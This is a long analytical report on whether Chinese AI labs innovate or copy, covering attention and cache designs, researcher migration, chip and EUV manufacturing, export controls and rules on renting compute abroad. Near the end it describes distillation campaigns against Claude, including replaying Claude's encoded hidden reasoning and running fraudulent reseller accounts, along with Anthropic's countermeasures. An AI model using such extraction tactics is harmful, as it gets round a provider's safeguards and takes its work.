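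DeepSeek has continued to shrink the cache. Its V4 models, released in 2026, merge the stored entries for neighbouring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 percent as much computation for each new token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, in which several layers share one cache and the model stores its numbers less precisely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts the main cache at 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, compared with 70 gigabytes at V3's rate. DeepSeek says the new model also performs better than V4 Flash. But the new model is about twice the size and was trained on more data, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra compression reduces quality.

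Moonshot took a different approach in Kimi Delta Attention, which it published in late 2025. Most layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. For each new token, the model looks up what the summary already holds and writes only the correction, while old information fades at rates the model learns. A fixed-size summary loses detail, so every fourth layer uses full attention. The design refines Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

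### Who uses these methods outside China

The best measured case of foreign adoption comes from Yandex, the Russian company that makes the assistant Alice AI. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on a broad test of knowledge, so Yandex adopted Kimi Delta Attention.

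The French company Mistral also seems to have used DeepSeek's cache compression. ApX, a website that collects model specifications, lists Mistral Large 3 with the same compressed cache size that DeepSeek uses, 512 numbers, and the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3.

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, says the design of its first model, Inkling, largely follows DeepSeek-V3 in one major respect. Both are mixtures of experts, which divide most layers into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Google researchers brought this technique to large language models, but training tends to send too many tokens to some experts. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use, which could make the model worse. Inkling uses DeepSeek's alternative, which gives each expert a small bonus or handicap when the model chooses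 among them and adjusts it after every training step.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they build their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how much they use Chinese methods. However, Epoch AI notes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

### Where the larger breakthroughs came from

Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. The table lists these with the Chinese inventions and one idea that is harder to attribute.

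| Idea | Where it came from | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections, 2015 | Microsoft Research, Beijing | Let developers train networks with many more layers |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Built language models around attention, which suits large numbers of chips |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | OpenAI | Let developers predict how much a larger model would improve |
| GRPO, 2024 | DeepSeek | Made reinforcement learning cheaper |
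| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | DeepSeek | Cut the memory needed for long texts |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI | Improved answers by having models work through problems at length |
| Compressed sparse attention, 2026 | DeepSeek | Cut the memory and computation needed for very long texts |

Nearly every large model now uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer. Chinese researchers developed them in Beijing while working for an American company. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by Stanford students in the Stanford Review, uses such examples to argue that China's own institutions produced little original AI research before about 2021.

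The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which did not exist until 2023 and so could not have invented the Transformer or discovered scaling laws. Reasoning models are a better test. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1, but OpenAI still produced the first reasoning model.

Greater efficiency can also let a model hold a million tokens in memory, so it can attempt longer tasks. A company that needs fewer chips to serve customers can use the rest for research. But once DeepSeek publishes a method, American companies can use it too, with many more chips.

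### What Chinese researchers say about their own work

Some of the sharpest critics of China's record on original AI research run its laboratories. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that "China will forever be a follower" unless it closes the gap between originality and imitation. It also reports that Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of Zhipu AI, says Chinese breakthroughs have optimised models but have not developed their underlying principles, and that he wants more work on the "intelligence ceiling".

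Tang also told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, he said, but most American models are closed, so this lead makes China look closer than it is. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* has a translation.

At the same event, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone proves a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months and often improve on it with few chips. He thought China had too few people willing to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He blamed the economy, the business environment and the culture.

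Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put more weight on compute. He said American companies devote a huge amount of it to next-generation research, while his team needed most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Lin gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of passing OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

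If Lin is right, more chips would bring more original research, but if Yao is right, many of the extra chips would go to safe projects. The two men may disagree only about emphasis, since Yao also listed chip production among China's main bottlenecks. Both had an interest in saying that China was behind, because a laboratory that wants more money or chips gains little by announcing that it has caught up. Still, their view fits the inventions in the table.

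### Where the researchers train and work

China trains far more leading AI researchers than it employs. The American think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a measure of origin.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
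| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The figures are four years old and leave out people at companies that publish little, but they show China training and keeping a growing share of AI researchers.

Newer conference figures point the same way. The Stanford Review says that at ICLR, another leading conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones by five to one in 2021, but the two countries were almost level in 2025. It doesn't explain how it assigned papers to countries. The number of papers is also a poor measure of influence. In 2024 ITIF, a Washington think tank, found that China led in the number of AI publications but that American ones had more citations. It nevertheless called the idea that China merely copies "false and outdated". Some Chinese work has clearly reached the top level, since a team from ByteDance and a Chinese university won a best-paper award at NeurIPS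 in 2024.

The students at the Stanford Review argue that America trained many of China's leading AI researchers, who then took home "the tacit art of doing research". That is less true of DeepSeek. In 2025 a team at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Some of those who hadn't may still have learned from people who had, or at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

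American AI companies pay researchers much more than Chinese ones do. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that this is one reason the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

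Some researchers do return to China. Yao studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, joined OpenAI in 2024 and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, according to EyeShenzhen (2026). He was a core researcher on AI agents at OpenAI, and at Tencent he also heads the departments for language models and AI infrastructure. A single hire doesn't establish a trend, but it can bring a company a good deal of tacit knowledge.

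### What Americans take from China

In spring 2025, students in a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning could use only Alibaba's Qwen models for their final projects. According to the Stanford Review, whose writers took the course, other notable classes there also use Qwen. Qwen's models are open-weight, so researchers can modify them freely, which they cannot do with ChatGPT.

Many developers have made the same choice. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to industry data cited in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital. The figures count adaptations, many of them small experiments, and don't measure how much people use them.

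Thinking Machines used a Chinese model's answers, as well as DeepSeek's published design, to build its model Inkling. It trained Inkling's base model from scratch, then began fine-tuning with examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Training on these examples took a small share of the fine-tuning compute, and most of the rest was used for reinforcement learning. In results Thinking Machines published in July 2026, Inkling scored close to Kimi K2.5 on several tests, including software repairs (77.6 percent to Kimi's 76.8) and advanced science questions (87.2 percent to 87.9).

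An American company was therefore doing roughly what Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing, except that Moonshot had let anyone download its model, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what Inkling gained from Kimi may originally have come from Claude. Sequoia, which invests in AI start-ups that would benefit, thinks American companies should be able to buy the right to train on American models directly.

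Americans have also copied Chinese work without acknowledgement. In 2024, a Stanford team's model, Llama 3-V, turned out to closely resemble one that Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had developed.

### Has copying fed Chinese research or displaced it?

DeepSeek made two of its most useful inventions before anyone accused it of distilling American models on a large scale. When o1 appeared, DeepSeek already had a reinforcement learning method that needed relatively little computing power, which helps explain how it followed so quickly with R1. In this case, research made copying faster, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

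Heavy copying also hasn't stopped Chinese labs from inventing. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash's new form of attention in September 2026, two months after the collection from Claude that Anthropic describes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July while it was also collecting from Claude, has a new way of passing information between its layers. Most models add every layer's output to a running total with equal weight, so any one layer counts for less as the total grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that each layer in K3 learns how much weight to give to the results of earlier groups of layers.

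But a laboratory can be inventive in one area and rely on copying in another. Many of the best-known Chinese inventions are in model architecture, which a chatbot's answers reveal almost nothing about. Distillation mainly helps with the later stages of training. DeepSeek says those stages involved "no algorithmic innovation" for V4.1 Flash and attributes the gains to better data and more training tasks. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories had distilled Claude "just to be fast" when they could have built their own infrastructure.

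This is only weak evidence that copying displaces research. Building good training tasks is research too, even if the algorithm is old. And a company with few chips might stick to proven methods whether or not it copied anyone.

A better test would compare laboratories before and after American companies made distillation harder. If copying had been taking the place of research, the heaviest copiers should then develop more new training methods. They should develop fewer if copying had been helping their research, because they would have to use staff and chips to replace the answers they used to get from Claude. ByteDance's ban on distilling outside models allows a similar comparison. Counting papers would not be enough, because a laboratory may keep its best ideas secret. It would be more convincing evidence of original research if a Chinese laboratory produced a new kind of model first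 and American laboratories then worked out how to rebuild it.

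## Can chips and the machines that make them be copied?

China could end its shortage of compute by making its own copies of the best AI chips, but chips are much harder to copy than models. A stolen file of weights works as well as the original, whereas a stolen chip design only shows where the transistors go. The thief still needs a factory that can make small enough transistors, including the machines, very pure materials, and engineers who can work out why chips fail.

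Making an AI chip involves printing a processor onto silicon, making special memory, and joining the two in a package. China can now do all three, though it does some much better than others.

### Huawei's designs

Huawei, the telecoms equipment company, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300, according to Epoch AI. The 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind.

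Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data. Bandwidth often limits how quickly a model can generate text, because the chip has to read the weights again for each token. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumed that it would cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300, which would make the two chips equal in bandwidth per dollar. But a memory shortage has since pushed the price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that cites Reuters. At that price, the 950DT provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and about a sixth as much computing power.

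Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. However, chips at opposite ends of the system share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this matters.

Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. They still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

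Huawei plans to release two more chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Inc. Russia says the first will arrive nine months ahead of schedule. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving its chips too.

### Printing small transistors with old machines

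Huawei's designers have to work with larger transistors than Nvidia's do. SMIC, the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors this advanced, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

The difference comes mainly from lithography. A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while TSMC also has extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To print details that are too fine for one DUV exposure, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with different patterns. Each extra exposure costs money and increases the risk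 that the patterns will be misaligned.

This method has taken SMIC further than many people expected, but not to the frontier. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor. SMIC had packed the transistors closer together than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

SMIC's factories are also slow. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Engineers who change an early step may therefore wait most of a year to test the finished chip, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

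SMIC does not publish its yields. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), a Russian news item, repeats a rumour that only 30 percent of the chips from its 7-nanometre process work. A figure like this means little without the size of the chip, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall on the wafer at random, then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the area of the die, a single piece of silicon, and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 35 percent for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18 percent for 665 and 12 percent for 800.

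This is probably why Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has smaller dies than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. The 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of them. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei cut its two dies to about 400 square millimetres each. By the formula, that doubles the yield, but it leaves less room for transistors.

### The attempt to copy an EUV machine

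Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must keep it in a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors.

Each of ASML's EUV lithography machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never managed to build a commercial EUV machine. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts the price of an EUV machine at $200–300 million. China cannot buy one because the United States has pressed the Dutch government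 since 2018 to block the sales.

China has built a prototype instead. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* retells a Reuters investigation that relied on people familiar with the project. A team in Shenzhen finished the machine, which takes up nearly a whole factory floor, in early 2025. Former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered parts of ASML's system. They would have brought the kind of tacit knowledge that the British laser builders could not get from papers. The project also took parts from older, second-hand ASML machines and from used Nikon and Canon equipment. Some of the parts came from ordinary online auctions.

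China's prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it. Earlier that year, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said China would need "many, many years" to get this far. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Huawei coordinates the work among state institutes and private companies.

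Unlike a prototype, which only has to work once, a production machine has to run all day at a cost that lets the factory make a profit. It must keep the light bright and steady, line up each layer within a few nanometres of the last, and stop stray particles from landing on the mirrors. The Chinese institute that leads the work on optics was still well behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. Factories also need masks, protective films and light-sensitive coatings that work with the machine. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV expert, told The Korea Herald that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume production within the next decade.

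Low and colleagues reach a similar view from ASML's history. They think forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV should start from the late 2030s and then be adjusted for other factors. For example, China's ability to learn from ASML's choices could justify an earlier date. But the forecast rests on a single case, because only ASML has ever produced EUV machines commercially. When China was again promoting its progress in October 2026, Jo (2026) judged that it was still far behind ASML, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

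China's progress with DUV machines, which are easier to make, is a partial test of the forecast. In June 2026 Low and colleagues suggested that China would produce immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type that SMIC needs, at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. By July a state-owned company in Shanghai had started making them and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. A person familiar with the machines said that they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The forecast may still be right, since making five machines that need more testing is not commercial-scale production, but it now seems less likely.

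*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the report is correct, the machine's builders have obtained its hardest component without learning to make it.

### Memory and the Samsung notebook

An AI processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary DRAM dies stacked and connected by thousands of vertical wires. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has become the fourth-largest in the world, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that it made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of the year.

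Stolen know-how seems to have helped CXMT become, in 2023, the first Chinese company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM, a type of memory chip. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer to CXMT of Samsung's process for making these chips, which Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing. According to the prosecutors, a researcher who was leaving Samsung copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand. CXMT also hired former Samsung managers, and it adapted the steps to its own equipment.

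The notebook probably saved CXMT years of experiments, but we can't tell how many from the prosecutors' account. Even with Samsung's recipe and people who had used it, CXMT did not reach mass production until seven years after its founding.

HBM is harder to make, because the manufacturer also has to stack the dies, connect them and keep them cool. CXMT decided to start making HBM3E, an advanced version, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output works. At SK Hynix of South Korea, the market leader, about 70 percent does, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Samsung is already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

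A small difference at each layer can produce such a large difference in yield. Suppose a stack has eight dies and works only if every layer does. If each layer succeeds about 96 percent of the time, 70 percent of stacks work, but if each succeeds 84 percent of the time, only 25 percent do. Real stacks fail for other reasons too, but the calculation shows why a factory that is good at ordinary DRAM can still be bad at HBM.

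Huawei's production depends on where it can find memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign HBM, and the stockpile should run out this year. The smuggling estimate is speculative, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, because CXMT planned only limited HBM3E production for the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware wrote in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

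### Packaging, where China is stronger

In the finished package, the processor and its memory sit side by side on a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of practice at packaging, because foreign chip companies have long paid them to do it. They can still buy most of the machines they need from abroad.

Huawei hopes to use this strength to get around its lack of EUV. Its LogicFolding method stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, released in 2026, increased transistor density by 54 percent. But if the factory doesn't test the dies before joining them, one bad die spoils the stack. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks of two phone-sized dies would work, compared with 1 or 2 percent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre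 dies. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser processors in 2028.

### How many wafers would match 100,000 Nvidia chips?

If Huawei's chips are weaker, China could try to make more of them. The number of wafers this takes is:

wafers = (Nvidia chips × performance ratio × dies per chip) ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose China wants to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The calculation makes these assumptions:

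- One B300 does as much low-precision calculation as 6.75 Ascend 950s, as Epoch AI's figures imply.
- Each Ascend has two dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 143 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.
- The die yield is 35 percent, from the defect formula. This is a guess, not a measurement.
- Packaging succeeds 80 percent of the time, the rate that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips.

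China would need 675,000 Ascend chips. At about 20 usable chips per wafer, that would take roughly 34,000 wafers. It would take about 59,000 wafers if only 20 percent of the dies worked, and about 17,000 if 70 percent did.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that SMIC would be able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, 34,000 wafers would take a little over half a month. MForum.ru attributes a much lower figure, 20,000 a month, to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei Asia, which would mean nearly two months. SMIC also has to make phone chips and fill other customers' orders.

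Matching Nvidia's entire output would be far harder. Epoch AI puts that output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. On the same assumptions about yield, China would need about 45 million Ascends. Making them would take about 190,000 wafers a month, around three times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity. SMIC might build that capacity in a few years, but memory is the tighter limit for now, because that many Ascends would need about 190 times as much HBM as Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies can supply to Huawei this year.

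These figures flatter Huawei, because they leave out its weaker software and the work of connecting almost seven times as many chips.

### How large is the compute gap?

Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects that this figure would be around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so adding the others would raise China's total only to about 5 percent of Nvidia's. Total American output is larger still, since Google also makes its own chips.

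Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggested that spending is just as uneven. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so yearly production is a better guide than a count of the total stock. But production understates how many chips Chinese developers can use, because they also obtain foreign ones.

Sources disagree on how many AI chips Nvidia and Huawei sell in China. *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 there in the first half of 2026, 34 percent of the market, and Huawei 572,000, but gives no source for the figures. Huawei estimates that it now outsells Nvidia in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, and Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has said that his company's share there had dropped to zero. These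 claims may cover different things or different months. If Báo Hà Tĩnh's figures are right and all the Nvidia chips were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, Nvidia supplied about twice as much compute as Huawei. If many were weaker models, the difference would be smaller.

China can buy some of these chips legally. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China and began deciding case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets out the change, also caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume that the seller ships to American customers. The cap would let in a great deal of compute if both governments allowed the sales, though the H200 is well behind Nvidia's newest chips.

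Companies also get hardware by evading export controls. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC this way, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in The Decoder. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Buying good processors was much quicker than copying TSMC's factory, but SMIC learned nothing from it about how to make them.

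Smuggling could substantially help Huawei without closing its gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible, and Huawei's output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Renting chips, and the rule of November 2026

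Chinese companies could also use chips that never entered China. From the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported far more advanced AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules barred Chinese companies from buying such chips but appeared to let them rent time on the chips in foreign data centres. Renting gives a developer the same compute as owning the chips, for as long as the contract lasts.

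On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is plenty to run a model but far too few to train a frontier model.

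The rule covers chips that are already in place as well as new ones. Data centres that supply a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). They also have to know who their customers' customers are, since a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary. The law firm says the rule does not define a "significant volume" or make clear whether a data centre has to add up the compute it supplies to separate Chinese customers. If it doesn't have to, several companies could each rent just under the limit.

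Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too, because the US government considers chips sent there especially likely to be diverted to China. The rule also tightens controls on companies that manufacture and package chips for others, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A scandal had increased the pressure to act. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents compute to Chinese firms. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign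 ministry called the new rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese developers, because the deadline for existing data centres has not passed.

### Do export controls hold China back or build its industry?

Supporters of export controls can cite nearly every figure from the supply chain as evidence that they work. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC. Without foreign HBM, Huawei cannot make enough fast chips, and Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have not stopped Huawei but have made its progress much harder, slower and more expensive.

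Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. In early 2023 SMIC used only 68 percent of its capacity. In the second quarter of 2026 it used almost 94 percent and had its first $3 billion quarter, because Chinese companies could no longer turn to TSMC for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, who planned to raise local products' share of their AI chip budgets from 30 to 46 percent within a year. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

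SMIC's surge in sales is weaker evidence of technical progress than it appears. Its co-chief executive said most of the surge came from supporting parts, such as power-management chips, rather than AI processors. A company can also earn record profits without improving much if its customers have no other supplier. China's chip industry is somewhere between the Soviet computer industry, which had captive customers, and Samsung, whose customers could buy elsewhere. Several Chinese chip designers compete for orders, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, but the designers all depend on SMIC for advanced processors made in China.

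The controls probably sped up Chinese efforts more than they started them. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, according to The Standard, and Washington did not restrict HBM until December of that year. Beijing was also funding a memory industry years earlier. But Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before the ban, which shows they expected it, so the threat of controls may have spurred their efforts before the controls took effect.

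Both sides can be right over different periods. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers have today, but they may give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Licensed sales of the H200 give Chinese laboratories more compute now, but Huawei loses orders and the help of those laboratories' engineers, who would otherwise be finding faults in its chips and software.

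## What happens to a copier when the leader changes course?

A follower that copies depends on the leader's decisions. In 2026, American AI companies kept rivals away from their models, argued about whether to slow down, and began handing much of their research to AI to speed up.

### Shutting out the distillers

Distilling Claude has become much harder since late summer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure covers Claude's reasoning but not its ordinary answers, which distillers can also train on. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

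Moonshot and DeepSeek had gained access to Claude's hidden reasoning by sending its coded form back in a new conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the system now checks whether anyone has altered the earlier conversation. The check covers all accounts on the newest models and recently opened accounts on several other models. On some models, an account can no longer use reasoning that an unrelated account produced.

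Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise attempts at extraction. The company bans persistent offenders, limits their use or charges them for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

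Even a 99 percent cut could leave a useful amount of data. If 1 percent of Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges a day still got through, Alibaba would need 50 days to collect 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the small models it distilled from R1. A frontier model would need far more, so the defences should most hinder developers who need a lot of new data.

They also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but some developers have had to rewrite their software. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that since 24 September, customers may also have to pay for requests that Anthropic blocks.

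The cost to Anthropic is less clear. Hindustan Times suggests that the company might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but that is probably too high for distillation alone. The percentage comes from Anthropic's filing for its share sale and covers all customers who broke its rules in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian report, puts these customers' payments at $1.66–2.33 billion. The customers include people whose only violation was using Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, such as Russia.

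Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last. It has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Distillers have recovered from bans before. In February Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one it lost.

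Distillers can also switch to another company's models. Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use, according to a person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. These may be good substitutes for many purposes, because Interconnects notes that developers mostly use other companies' models to process and refine data they already have, and that many models can do this.

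Anthropic also cannot take back the answers that Chinese companies have already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can reuse the results of one expensive query by keeping the useful answers and training on them again, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Those answers will lose value as Claude improves, but the companies will still have them.

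The US government could make copying riskier even where it can't prevent it. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. A company that sells abroad or rents foreign chips would lose much more from these penalties than from a closed account.

### Keeping the best models back

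A laboratory can make distillation almost impossible by not selling a model. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most compute could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

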